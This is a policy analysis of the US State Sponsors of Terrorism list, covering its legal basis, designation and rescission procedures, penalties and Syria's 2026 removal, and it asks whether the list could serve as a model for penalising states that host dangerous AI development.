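# The US State Sponsors of Terrorism List as a Model for Listing States That Host Dangerous AI Work

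## The terrorism list and the idea of an AI equivalent

The State Sponsors of Terrorism list is the US government's list of foreign governments that have, in the words of US law, "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". The Secretary of State, who heads the State Department (the US foreign ministry), decides which governments go on it. The first list dates from 29 December 1979. Adding a government is called designation, and removing one is called rescission. Designation cuts a government off from American arms and most American aid, restricts trade and finance with its country, and exposes it to lawsuits in American courts.

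Cuba, Iran and North Korea are on the list as of early December 2026. Syria was the fourth country until the United States removed it on 24 August 2026 (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the decision in *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) after a required 45-day notice to Congress ended, citing the new Syrian government's steps against terrorism since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. The list has not changed since. On 2 December, International Business Times' *After Nearly 50 Years On America's Terrorism Blacklist* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had cleared Syria to receive US arms.

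The list names only governments. The US government keeps other lists for armed groups, companies and individuals, and a country can leave one list while people connected with it stay on another. On the day Syria came off, Rubio also ended the "Specially Designated Global Terrorist" designation of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that Syria's president used to lead. But some people who had held posts in the group remained under separate sanctions, according to *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026), a client note from the Washington law firm Steptoe.

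The list is technically three lists, one for each of three statutes, according to *North Korea* (2015) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. In practice, officials and journalists speak of one list. The State Department's public description of it, *State Sponsors of Terrorism*, groups the resulting penalties into four categories: restrictions on foreign aid, a ban on arms exports and sales, controls on "dual-use" exports (civilian goods that also have military uses), and miscellaneous financial and other restrictions.

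Sanctions are legal restrictions on trade, payments, aid or travel that a government imposes on another country, or on particular people and firms, to punish them or change what they do.

An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology to a given country. When a country is put on the list, more exports to it need a licence. After Libya left the list in 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation in the Export Administration Regulations of the United States' Rescission* (2006) lifted the licence requirement for most goods outside the Commerce Department's control list but kept it for many sensitive ones.

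Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can normally sue a state in another state's courts. The terrorism exception in US law removes that protection from listed states for certain acts. Steptoe expects Syria to be much better placed to claim immunity for events from 24 August 2026.

### Every state the United States has listed

Eight governments have appeared on the list. The Duck of Minerva's *Terrorism* (2005), a post on an international-relations blog, gives the entry dates of the six then listed, and KALW (2015), a San Francisco radio station, confirms that the first list dates from 29 December 1979. Sources disagree by weeks or months on when countries were removed, mostly because a president acts before a rescission takes legal effect. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021) dates Libya's removal to 12 May 2006,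 while the export rule gives 30 June. The report gives both June and October 2008 for North Korea. The dates below are the effective ones.

| State | Entry | Exit | Re-entry | Second exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 29 December 1979 | February 1982 | 13 September 1990 | October 2004 |
| Libya | 29 December 1979 | 30 June 2006 | – | – |
| South Yemen | 29 December 1979 | 1990 | – | – |
| Syria | 29 December 1979 | 24 August 2026 | – | – |
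| Cuba | 1 March 1982 | 29 May 2015 | 12 January 2021 | Still listed |
| Iran | 19 January 1984 | Still listed | – | – |
| North Korea | 20 January 1988 | 11 October 2008 | November 2017 | Still listed |
| Sudan | 12 August 1993 | 14 December 2020 | – | – |

The list has always been short, with between three and seven governments on it. It held seven from August 1993 to October 2004. Of the eight governments ever listed, all but Iran have been removed at some point, and three of those were later put back.

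The State Department last added a new country to the terrorism list in 1993, when it listed Sudan. Every addition since then has been a country returning to the list. This matters for using the list as a model, because every country on an AI list would be new.

### Why a government might want an AI version

Private firms build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. A government may conclude that a project in another country is dangerous because, for example, the system could help people make biological weapons or its developers may lose control of it. The government's regulators have no authority there. The government can put pressure on the firm by cutting off its chip supply or barring it from the government's domestic market, but this works only to the extent that the firm needs those things and cannot find them elsewhere.

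The state that hosts the project has much more direct power over it. It can send inspectors into the data centre, revoke a permit, shut off the electricity or arrest the directors. An outside government that cannot reach the project may therefore try to penalise the host for leaving the project alone.

In 2004, acting on recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, Congress widened the meaning of repeated support for terrorism, the criterion for listing a state, to include providing sanctuary. A government provides sanctuary when it knowingly lets a terrorist group use its territory, whether by consent, tolerance or disregard. It can therefore meet the criterion by knowingly allowing a group to train, raise funds or recruit there, even if it neither paid for nor planned an attack. An AI host-state list would apply the same idea to AI developers, naming states that host AI work judged dangerous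 and imposing penalties on them.

The parallel is weaker than it looks. Terrorist groups are outlawed almost everywhere, so a government that shelters one has made an unusual choice. AI developers are ordinarily lawful businesses, and most governments would be glad to have the taxes and jobs they bring. Asking whether a government knowingly tolerates the activity helps identify sponsors of terrorism, but every country with an AI industry knowingly tolerates AI development. An AI list would therefore depend entirely on which work counts as "dangerous".

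The other difficulty is timing, because an AI list would be most useful before anything had gone wrong. The terrorism statutes concern support that a government has already given, and a designation may follow an attack. The United States listed North Korea, for example, after investigators implicated it in the bombing of a South Korean airliner that killed 115 people. An official listing a state for its AI work would have to rely on a forecast of what a system could do, and the accused state could truthfully reply that no one had been hurt.

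### Provisional definitions

An AI host state is a state where an AI project takes place, whether or not the state runs or funds it. The definition is deliberately wide, so a country counts as a host even if a foreign company rents a data centre there. A project with its engineers in one country and its computers in another has two hosts.

"Dangerous AI work" is harder to define. A working definition is training or running an AI system that the listing government judges capable of causing mass casualties, or harm on a similar scale, outside the host state's borders, where the developer lacks safeguards that would reliably prevent this. This definition excludes most commercial AI. It also excludes a government's use of AI to watch or repress its own citizens, however objectionable, because the list is meant to address dangers that cross borders.

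The definition is adequate for identifying the subject, but a government could not defend a designation with it. It provides no way to measure a system's capabilities, and it does not specify who would inspect the safeguards or how a government could learn about a project that the host wanted to keep secret. The phrase "the listing government judges" also gives that government a great deal of discretion.

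### Whether anyone has proposed such a list

As of December 2026, no government is known to keep a list of states that host dangerous AI work, and no one is known to have published a proposal to copy the terrorism list for that purpose. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence about what officials have considered in private, and someone may have proposed the idea under another name. People have tried to copy the list for ransomware and for wrongful detention.

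The AI host-state list is therefore hypothetical. The version examined here borrows three parts from the terrorism list: a senior official's formal finding about a government, penalties that follow from the finding, and a legal procedure for removal. A treaty body or a group of allies might design an AI list quite differently, but the terrorism list has been in use for more than four decades, so its parts can be judged on how they have worked.

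### Four tests for a list

A country that keeps a list of this kind threatens other governments with penalties for certain conduct and promises relief if they stop. Four tests of the list follow from this: a clear trigger, penalties that matter, a credible way to get off the list, and even-handed use. They apply equally to the terrorism list and an AI equivalent.

The terrorism list does only moderately well at letting a government tell in advance what would put it on the list. A 2015 Congressional Research Service report describes the sort of conduct that the Secretary of State considers, including training and arming a terrorist organisation, financing it, and abetting the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The criteria do not specify what type of incident counts, how serious the activity must be or how long it must last. Some analysts suspect that the vagueness is intentional, because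 it leaves the Secretary and the President free to weigh other interests. That freedom is convenient for the government keeping the list, but it weakens deterrence, since a state that cannot tell which conduct would get it listed has less reason to avoid that conduct.

Penalties matter when they take away something the listed state needs, so the same designation can hurt one country badly and another hardly at all. When Congress was debating whether to relist North Korea, the same 2015 report concluded that doing so was unlikely to cause much direct economic damage, at least in the short term. US trade with North Korea had stayed at virtually zero even after the country's removal from the list in 2008, and other US laws already blocked most business. The report did predict a significant effect on diplomacy.

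Syria's position in 2026 was very different from North Korea's. The new government wanted foreign investment to pay for reconstruction, which the World Bank had estimated would cost $216 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) said the designation might be deterring investors, but that the country's undeveloped banking system might also be holding back recovery. Rubio went further and said that the rescission removed the last major barriers to private investment. He had an interest in presenting it that way, but the contrast with North Korea holds. A government considering listing an AI host state would have to find out what that state needs from it and could not get elsewhere.

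A listed state needs a credible way off the list, because it has little reason to give in if the penalties will continue regardless. US law provides one, and presidents have used it. As of July 2026, Congress had never formally disapproved the rescission of a listing, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a later administration can relist a government, as one did with Cuba less than six years after its removal, so a state weighing difficult concessions has to consider how long the reward will last.

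With AI, it is also unclear what a host state would have to show to prove that the dangerous work had stopped. The state can close a data centre, but a trained model is a set of files that someone may have copied beforehand.

A list is used even-handedly if the same conduct brings the same result for a friend as for a rival, and the record gives grounds to doubt that the terrorism list has been used this way. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2015 that diplomatic and policy considerations had weighed heavily both in keeping North Korea on the list from 2000 to 2007 and in the Secretary of State's decision to remove it, even though most of the conditions behind the listing had changed little. A government may have good reasons for using a list in bargaining, but other countries then come to read the list as a guide to American diplomacy and have less reason to back it with penalties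 of their own. An AI list kept by the United States would face this objection from the start, because the United States is itself a leading AI host state.

The tests also conflict with one another. Heavier penalties mean that a government loses more by designating a large trading partner, which gives it a stronger motive to find that the partner's conduct falls just short of the trigger. The United States has mostly applied the terrorism list to countries with which it did little business. Countries able to host frontier AI projects are likely to be richer and better connected, and listing one would do much more harm to the listing government's own interests.

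## How a government is put on the list and taken off it

The list of terrorism sponsors consists of the foreign governments with a finding in force that each "has repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". Three US statutes attach penalties to this finding, but no US statute orders the Secretary of State to keep a list.

Section 620A of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 bars most aid to listed countries, and section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act bars arms exports to them. Section 1754(c) of the Export Controls Act of 2018 requires licences for exports to them that the Commerce Department controls. It replaced section 6(j) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, under which the United States had listed Iran, Sudan, Syria and North Korea.

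The aid and arms laws require only the finding about terrorism. According to the U.S. Code, the export law also requires a finding that the goods "could make a significant contribution to the military potential" of the country or could enhance its ability to support terrorism. The 1979 version used "would" instead of "could", so the present test is easier to meet.

A finding made under the aid law or the arms law also meets the terrorism test in the export law. The aid and arms laws have no matching clause, so their text requires a Secretary who wants every penalty to apply to make the finding under both.

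### From a notice requirement to a list

Congress added section 620A, the oldest of the three provisions, in 1976, originally to end aid to countries that granted sanctuary to international terrorists, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

The export provision started as a reporting duty. *Public Law 96-72* (1979) required the Secretaries of Commerce and State to notify two congressional committees before approving certain exports to a country found to have repeatedly supported terrorism. The duty covered goods or technology worth more than $7 million that would help the country's military or its support for terrorism. The provision did not prohibit these exports, and it included no procedure for withdrawing a finding. The Reagan administration apparently dropped Iraq from the list in 1982 without consulting Congress, according to a New York Times report quoted by the Congressional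 Research Service.

Over the next decade Congress turned this duty into a lasting legal status. A 1985 amendment kept each finding in force until the President justified withdrawing it and certified, with 30 days' notice, that the country had not supported terrorism for six months and had promised not to support it in future. In 1986 Congress lowered the threshold for notice from $7 million to $1 million. It also added section 40 to the arms law, which banned arms exports to any country with a finding under the export law.

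Most of the present system dates from 1989, when Congress removed the dollar threshold, so that every export under the Act to a listed country needed a licence. Congress also required the Secretary to publish each finding and created the two removal procedures that still apply. It changed the aid law to match, replacing a presidential finding about sanctuary or other support with the Secretary's finding of repeated support.

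In 2004 Congress added sanctuary to the export law's definition of support, and in 2018 it repealed the 1979 Act almost entirely. A transition clause in the U.S. Code kept existing findings in force "as if" the Secretary had made them under section 1754(c), so the repeal took no government off the list. The public notice that relisted Cuba in January 2021 still cited section 6(j), more than two years after Congress had repealed it.

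### What the Secretary has to find

The law sets no number of incidents or period of time for "repeatedly." The Secretary of State could find that two incidents many years apart were enough, or that a dozen were too few. At least in its ordinary meaning, the word does rule out listing a government for a single act. If a list of AI host states copied this wording, a state could not be listed until it had contributed to harm more than once.

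None of the three statutes defines "support" in general. The nearest thing to a definition is in another law, the U.S. Code's *Annual country reports on terrorism*, which requires the Secretary to report to Congress every year on terrorism abroad. The report must cover any "significant support" from the countries it assesses. Examples include money, political backing, diplomatic recognition, sanctuary, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a country's voting record on terrorism at the United Nations. These examples apply to the report and do not limit what can justify a designation.

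The three statutes don't define "international terrorism" either. The annual-report law defines terrorism as "premeditated, politically motivated violence perpetrated against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or ...", and treats it as international when it involves the citizens or territory of more than one country. Under that definition, an open attack by a country's regular army is not terrorism, and neither is a massacre committed for money. But the definition applies only to the annual report, so a Secretary making a designation can consult it but does not have to follow it.

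In 1989, Congress excluded from the term a government's use of armed force in self-defence, so long as the force complies with international law. The U.S. Code's *Transactions with countries supporting acts of international terrorism* shows that Congress later extended the term in the arms law to cover some help with weapons, adding nuclear weapons and materials in 1994 and chemical, biological and radiological weapons in 2002. A government can now meet the arms law's test by wilfully aiding an individual or group to develop or acquire such a weapon, even if nobody uses it.

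The weapons clause is the part of the trigger most relevant to AI, because help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers people attribute to advanced systems. Since the help has to be wilful, the clause would cover a government that deliberately gave a terrorist group an AI system to design a pathogen, but probably not one that merely let a company release a system that a terrorist group later misused.

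### What is left of the sanctuary test

The sanctuary test that Congress added in 2004 is no longer part of the criterion for listing a state. The test, in section 6(j) of the 1979 Act, defined repeated support to include the "recurring use of any part of the territory" as a sanctuary for terrorists. Congress left this definition out of section 1754(c) when it repealed the Act. The arms law never had such a definition, and Congress had removed the aid law's sanctuary wording in 1989.

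The test remains in the law on the annual report, which still defines a sanctuary as territory that a government knowingly lets terrorists use, including as a transit point. The definition excludes countries already on the terrorism list. Any other country that meets it faces no penalties, but the Secretary's report assesses it in detail, including how much the government knows and what it has done to eliminate the sanctuary.

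The repeal may have made little practical difference. "Support" has no general definition, so a Secretary can still decide that sheltering a terrorist group counts as support, and the annual-report law treats sanctuary as a form of support. Congress was also replacing an entire export-control statute at the time, so dropping the definition doesn't necessarily mean it had changed its mind about sanctuary. But a Secretary who lists a state for sanctuary today has to rely on an interpretation of "support", whereas a Secretary in 2005 could have cited the statute.

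An AI host-state list would most need to borrow the idea that a government is responsible for what it knowingly tolerates. US law does not currently expressly penalize such toleration with listing, which weakens the terrorism list as a precedent for AI.

The knowledge requirement would also matter for an AI list. Under the definition, a government that did not know about a camp was not providing sanctuary. When Congress wrote the test, it formally found that terrorists often sought sanctuary in remote regions and failing states, where a government may not know what is going on or be able to stop it. Most host states would know that a large data centre existed, but many would not know what its tenants were training in it.

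### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Secretary of State makes the finding alone. The three provisions do not require a vote in Congress, advance notice to Congress or the President's signature, although in practice a Secretary would be very unlikely to list a country against the President's wishes.

The statutes set no standard of proof and do not specify what evidence the Secretary of State must consider. The Secretary has to publish the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but not the intelligence behind it. The export law allows the published version to leave out confidential information.

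These provisions give the accused government no right to be warned in advance, see the evidence, reply to it or appeal to a court. A lawsuit might still succeed, but the listed state would need to find a legal basis elsewhere and persuade judges to review a foreign-policy decision for which Congress had set no standard of proof. Its realistic remedy is to negotiate with the United States.

The provisions also impose no duty on the Secretary to investigate a government or to list one that appears to qualify. The penalties apply "if" the Secretary makes the finding. Congress can order the Secretary to report on whether a government meets the criteria, as it did for North Korea in 2017, with a deadline of 31 October. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson missed the deadline and then relisted the country on 17 November.

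This procedure would appeal to a government worried about a foreign AI project because it lets the government act quickly and on secret intelligence. However, other governments have no way to check the finding. That is a bigger problem for an AI list than for the terrorism list, because the capabilities of an unreleased AI system are not public in the way a bombing is.

### States "not fully cooperating"

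US law has a milder category for governments that fail to help against terrorism. Congress created it in 1996 as section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, *Transactions with countries not fully cooperating with United States antiterrorism efforts*. If the President certifies to Congress by 15 May that a country "is not cooperating fully" with those efforts, the law bars sales and export licences for defence goods and services to that country for the fiscal year that begins in that calendar year.

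The certification does not accuse the country of supporting terrorism. The ban covers only defence trade and expires after one fiscal year unless the President makes a new certification. Under the U.S. Code, the President can exempt a particular transaction by determining that it is "important to the national interests of the United States".

An AI version of this category might be easier to operate than the main list, because outsiders could establish that a government had refused to answer questions about a project, or to admit inspectors, without first measuring what the AI system can do. But a state might have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting military or commercial secrets, and a list based on cooperation would treat it the same way as a state with something dangerous to hide.

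### The two routes off the list

The Secretary can rescind a designation only after the President has sent Congress a report. All three statutes let the President choose between two kinds of report.

Under the change-of-government route, the President must certify in a report to Congress that there has been "a fundamental change in the leadership and policies" of the government, that the government is not supporting international terrorism, and that it has given assurances that it will not do so in future. The report has to reach Congress before the rescission takes effect, but there is no minimum waiting period, so in principle the Secretary could rescind the designation the day after the President sends it.

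The six-month route does not require a change of government. The President must certify in a report to Congress that the government has provided no support for international terrorism during the preceding six months and has given the same assurances about the future. The report must also justify the rescission and reach Congress at least 45 days before it takes effect.

A president who has legal grounds for both the change-of-government route and the six-month route can choose either. President Trump used the six-month route for Syria in 2026, as the Congressional Research Service noted that July, even though a new leadership had replaced the Assad government in 2024.

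South Yemen came off the list without following either route, because it merged with North Yemen in 1990 and ceased to exist as a separate state.

Neither route requires much proof. The President certifies the facts, and the statutes do not provide for an outside inspector or specify what form the assurances must take. The six-month period is also short compared with most countries' time on the list, and nobody has to announce when it begins. The Secretary has sometimes published a notice that a designation was under review, but the law does not require one.

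The conditions concern only terrorism. A listed government does not have to compensate victims, hold elections or give up a weapons programme to qualify. When the United States has asked for such things, it has been using its freedom to refuse a rescission. The President has no duty to send the report, so a government can meet every condition and stay on the list. This makes the prospect of removal less credible than the short list of conditions suggests.

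The six-month certification would be a poor test for an AI list. Six months without money or weapons from a government leaves a terrorist group worse off. A six-month pause in AI training would achieve much less, since any copies of a finished model would still work.

### How Congress could block a removal

Since 1991 the arms law has given Congress a special procedure for stopping a rescission. Congress can prohibit the rescission by enacting a joint resolution within 45 days of receiving the President's report. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the President's signature to become law.

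The procedure is designed to stop opponents from defeating the resolution by delaying it. If the responsible committee has not acted after 15 calendar days, the resolution leaves the committee automatically. Each chamber can debate it for at most ten hours, and members cannot amend it. Congress borrowed these rules from a 1984 law about funding for military operations in Nicaragua.

Even so, Congress's power to block a removal is weak, because the President who proposed the removal can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. On a plain reading of the statute, Congress would have to complete all of this, including the override, within the 45 days.

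The procedure also covers only the six-month route. If the President certifies a fundamental change of leadership and policies, the arms law gives Congress no special way to object. Congress could still pass an ordinary law to keep a country listed, but that bill would not be guaranteed a vote, and the President could veto it too.

It is also unclear whether the blocking procedure applies to every designation. The aid and export laws contain no such procedure, and the resolution's text refers specifically to a finding under section 40 of the arms law. Syria's designation began under the old export law and continued under the new one, so the Congressional Research Service warned in July 2026 that there might be questions about whether the procedure applied to it. The same questions could arise for Iran, which the Secretary also listed under the old export law.

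This doubt has a reasonable answer. The arms ban applies only to countries with a finding under section 40, so if the United States enforces the ban against a country, it presumably considers such a finding to be in force. Blocking the rescission of that finding would then preserve the export penalties too, because the export law adopts findings made under the arms law. But Congress has never enacted a blocking resolution, so this argument is untested.

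Members of Congress have more often objected in ways that had no legal force. After Libya's removal in 2006, for example, the Senate adopted a resolution urging the President not to accept a Libyan ambassador's credentials without assurances about compensation for victims. Members also introduced measures before North Korea's removal in 2008, but neither chamber took them up. The requirement to report to Congress has not given members control over which governments leave the list, but it does give them a date by which to demand explanations, which may have some influence on a president.

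### Waivers and the absence of a review

The United States can also relax the penalties on a government that stays on the list. Each statute allows exceptions for particular aid, arms transactions or exports, under its own conditions.

| | Aid law (section 620A) | Arms law (section 40) | Export law (section 1754(c)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exception covers | Specified aid for a specified period | One transaction | One export licence |
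| Reason required | National security interests or humanitarian reasons | "Essential to the national security interests" | National interest |
| Notice to Congress | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Special procedure to block removal from the list | None | Joint resolution, for the six-month route only | None |

The arms waiver has the most demanding requirements. The President must consult the foreign affairs committees of both chambers and tell Congress what the items are, who will receive them, and the price at each step of the deal. Under the original 1986 law, the President needed only to find that an export was "important to the national interests", but the waiver lapsed after 90 days unless Congress extended it. The current law sets a stricter standard but no fixed expiry date.

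Under the aid law, humanitarian reasons cannot justify a waiver for security assistance or for financing from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that supports American exports. A waiver under the aid law also cannot authorise anything the arms law prohibits.

Some arms transfers and aid can also go ahead without a waiver. The arms ban does not apply to transactions covered by the separate reporting rules for intelligence activities. Congress often provides aid "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a phrase in spending bills that can override the aid ban.

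These exceptions let the United States send food aid or approve a particular export without declaring that a government has reformed. They would be useful on an AI list too, for instance to let a listed state buy security software that protects a dangerous model from theft. But each exception also reduces the pressure on the listed government, and a firm that wants to trade with it has to wait for officials to decide case by case.

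None of the three statutes requires the Secretary to review a designation at fixed intervals, and the finding that a government sponsors terrorism has no expiry date. Yet Congress had put a time limit on other measures of the same kind. Under the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, for example, export controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons expired after a year unless the President extended them.

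The annual terrorism report is a partial substitute because it gives Congress regular information about state support for terrorism. But the Secretary does not have to reconsider any designation in response to the report, and the removal process does not start when a year's report contains no new evidence against a listed government. In December 2025, Congress moved the report's deadline from 30 April to 31 October, according to the U.S. Code.

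An administration can leave a government on the list without making any decision, but to remove one, the President must certify that government's conduct to Congress and take the blame if it later supports an attack. This difference in political risk favours keeping old designations. Keeping them would be harder to defend for AI, because a system that seemed dangerous when the Secretary listed its host might, two years later, be weaker than models anyone could download.

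## What designation does to aid, arms sales, trade and finance

When the Secretary of State designates a government, penalties follow under a series of US laws. The three statutes behind the list restrict aid, arms and other exports. Other laws on banking, tax, tariffs and visas refer back to the Secretary's finding and add penalties of their own. Most of these are automatic, meaning that they apply without any further decision, but officials can relax nearly all of them. Apart from exposing a state to lawsuits, designation has these main effects:

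| Penalty | Legal source | What officials can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on most foreign aid | Foreign Assistance Act, section 620A | The President can waive it for specified aid |
| Ban on arms exports | Arms Export Control Act, section 40 | The President can waive it for a single transaction |
| Licences for dual-use exports | Export Controls Act, section 1754(c) | The Commerce Department writes the detailed rules and grants licences |
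| US opposition to World Bank and IMF support | International Financial Institutions Act, section 1621 | Other member countries can outvote the United States |
| Criminal ban on financial dealings with the government | 18 U.S.C. 2332d | The Treasury can make exceptions, and has made a very wide one |
| Loss of the foreign tax credit | Internal Revenue Code, section 901(j) | The President can waive it |
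| Loss of tariff preferences for developing countries | Trade Act of 1974, section 502 | The President can override it in the national economic interest |
| Limits on temporary visas | 8 U.S.C. 1735 | The Secretary of State can clear individual applicants |

### Aid and development lending

The aid ban covers most assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, as well as food aid, the Peace Corps (a US volunteer programme) and the Export-Import Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service. The harm depends on what the country would otherwise have received. A poor country may lose a great deal, while a rich one might be affected only by the loss of Export-Import Bank financing for American goods.

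The United States must also oppose a listed country's membership in international lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and oppose financial help from them. This duty binds only the American vote, which is too small to block an ordinary loan alone. In August 2026, the World Bank gave Syria a $100 million grant to modernise its financial sector while the country was still on the list, as the lawyer Rachel Alpert noted in Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria’s Economic Reintegration* (2026).

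### Arms and dual-use goods

The arms ban applies to sales by the US government, exports by private firms, and credits and guarantees for buying weapons. The State Department enforces it through its arms-export regulations, under which officials refuse licence applications for listed countries as a matter of policy. The ban matters most to governments that buy American weapons or hope to, and few listed governments have done either.

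The rules on dual-use goods affect many more businesses. The Commerce Department places listed countries in Country Group E:1. Exporters need a licence to send these countries anything on the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology, according to *State Department Announces Plan to End Syria's Status as State Sponsor* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The list includes advanced AI chips, but also items that the department controls only for "anti-terrorism" reasons, such as many ordinary computers and civil aircraft parts. Firms can send those items to most of the world without a licence.

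When a country is in Group E:1, US export rules also cover more of the foreign-made goods sold to it. For most destinations, a foreign-made product is exempt if controlled American content is no more than 25 per cent of its value. For E:1 countries the threshold is 10 per cent, as Steptoe explains. For example, a German company that builds a $100,000 machine with $15,000 of controlled American parts can generally sell it to Brazil without considering US export law, but a sale to an E:1 country falls under that law. A listing therefore restricts some trade between two foreign countries, even if neither government agrees with the listing.

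The statute requires a licence for militarily useful exports and the accompanying notice to Congress. The Commerce Department created Group E:1 and the 10 per cent threshold in its own regulations. When a country leaves the list, the department has to amend those regulations before exporters get the full benefit.

### The criminal ban on financial dealings

The harshest penalty on paper is criminal. Since 1996 it has been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a "United States person" to engage in a financial transaction with a listed government. The U.S. Code's *Financial transactions* applies the term to US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. The offence covers dealings with the government rather than with the whole country, although the difference may be small where the state owns the banks and ports.

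The statute lets the Treasury make exceptions by regulation, and the main exception removes most of the ban. It permits financial transactions with a listed government that is not under another Treasury sanctions programme. The only transfers it excludes are donations from that government to an American and transfers from it that the American knows or has reasonable cause to believe pose "a risk of furthering terrorist acts in the United States". PocketLaw's *Certain financial transactions with Terrorism List Governments authorized* reproduces the regulation.

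Ordinary commerce is therefore legal under this law. If no other sanctions applied, an American engineering firm with any export licences it needed could repair a listed government's power station and accept payment. But the firm's bank would have to be satisfied that the payment carried no terrorism risk, and it could be criminally prosecuted if it judged badly.

### Tax, tariffs and visas

An American company that pays tax abroad can normally subtract that tax from its US tax bill. Section 901(j) of the Internal Revenue Code denies this credit for tax paid to a listed government, so the company may pay tax twice on the same profit. This discourages investment without prohibiting it. The Trade Act also excludes listed countries from the Generalized System of Preferences, which lowers tariffs on goods from developing countries. This exclusion matters only to a country poor enough to qualify.

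The visa rules affect private citizens. A consular officer cannot give a temporary visa to someone from a listed country unless the State Department determines that the applicant is not a threat. Under a 2015 law, most foreigners who could otherwise visit the United States without a visa need one if they have travelled to a listed country. A German who takes a holiday in Havana, for example, has to apply for a visa before visiting New York. This gives tourists a reason to avoid Cuba even though their own governments do not object to the trip.

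### Syria between June 2025 and August 2026

Syria is the best available test of what designation does without broader sanctions. On 30 June 2025, President Trump ended the comprehensive sanctions programme by revoking six executive orders (Katten, *The United States Removes Syria from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List*, 2026), but Syria stayed on the terrorism list for almost fourteen more months. This period is also the closest precedent for an AI host state, which would probably have fairly normal trade with the United States until it was listed.

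Ordinary trade with Syria became much easier while the country was still on the list. In September 2025 a Commerce Department rule (Federal Register, 2025) created License Exception Syria Peace and Prosperity. Exporters no longer needed to apply for a licence to send Syria goods that are not on the Commerce Control List, unless separate restrictions applied to the buyer or the intended use. The department also extended an existing exemption for consumer communications devices to Syria. It made licences easier to get for some controlled goods, including equipment for telecommunications, sanitation and power generation.

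The department could do this because the restrictions on everyday goods had come mainly from other measures. The Syria Accountability Act of 2003 required the President to choose from a list of penalties, and in 2004 President George W. Bush chose a ban on nearly all American products except food and medicine. Trump waived that ban in the same order that ended the comprehensive sanctions.

The listing kept tighter limits on sensitive goods. Syria remained in Group E:1, with the 10 per cent threshold for American content, and officials still had to notify Congress before licensing anything that could help the Syrian military. This duty also limited an exemption for aircraft and ship equipment and spare parts. The Commerce Department confined it to items that were off the Commerce Control List or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, because more sensitive parts might have improved the army's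 logistics and so required notice to Congress.

The bans on most aid and on arms also remained. However, it is hard to judge the list's separate effect from the arms ban, because the Syria Accountability Act and a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons also blocked American weapons. The State Department waived the remaining arms restrictions under both laws on the day it took Syria off the list, according to *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), an advisory from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. If the department had only rescinded the designation, Syria would still have been unable to buy American arms.

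Other laws also affected investors and banks for part of the period. Until Congress repealed it on 18 December 2025, the Caesar Act exposed foreign companies to sanctions for certain business in Syria, although the administration had temporarily waived it. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian president's former group, was still under separate terrorism sanctions. The Treasury had to issue a general licence, a standing permission that requires no application, to keep dealings with the new government legal despite those sanctions.

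The eight months after the Caesar Act's repeal therefore provide the clearest evidence of the listing's effect. But they don't isolate it completely, because the sanctions on Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham ended on the same day as the listing. If investment in Syria rises after August 2026, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from each decision.

Some changes took effect immediately on 24 August. OFAC's *Removal of Syria's designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) announced that the Treasury's regulations on listed governments no longer applied to Syria, and the country became eligible for American aid and Export-Import Bank support. A month later the Treasury deleted a Syria-specific licence from those regulations because nobody needed it any more, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *September 24, 2026* (2026).

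The export rules took longer to change. In late August, Steptoe warned exporters that Syria was still in Group E:1 and that they still needed an exemption or a licence for everything except basic food and medicine. Miller & Chevalier had expected the Commerce Department to revise its rules soon after the removal, but thought that some controls might survive. The President could permanently end the controls under the Syria Accountability Act only by certifying several things, including that Syria had given assurances about missiles and weapons of mass destruction, a promise that removal from the terrorism list does not require.

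### Over-compliance

The law permitted most civilian business with Syria from late 2025, but banks kept avoiding the country. This is over-compliance, which means refusing lawful business because the legal risk or cost seems too high.

The most direct evidence is a letter of 1 July 2026 in which Representative Joe Wilson, a Republican, and the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren urged Rubio to take Syria off the list (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). They wrote that banks, including some in allied countries, were reluctant to process Syria-related payments or to finance American and allied companies' projects there. American banks had told them that the listing created too many risks at once, including fines, reputational damage, insurance problems and the loss of correspondent banking relationships. A correspondent bank holds accounts for other banks and passes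 on their international payments, so a foreign bank that loses its American correspondents may struggle to handle dollars at all.

A bank has reason to refuse a payment to Damascus, because checking who is behind it can cost more than the fee the bank would earn. The bank could also face prosecution or a lawsuit from victims if the money reaches a terrorist group. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a large French bank, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions connected with Sudan, Iran and Cuba. All three countries were on the terrorism list at the time, although the charges concerned US embargoes. The size of that penalty may make compliance officers wary of any listed country, whether or not it is under an embargo.

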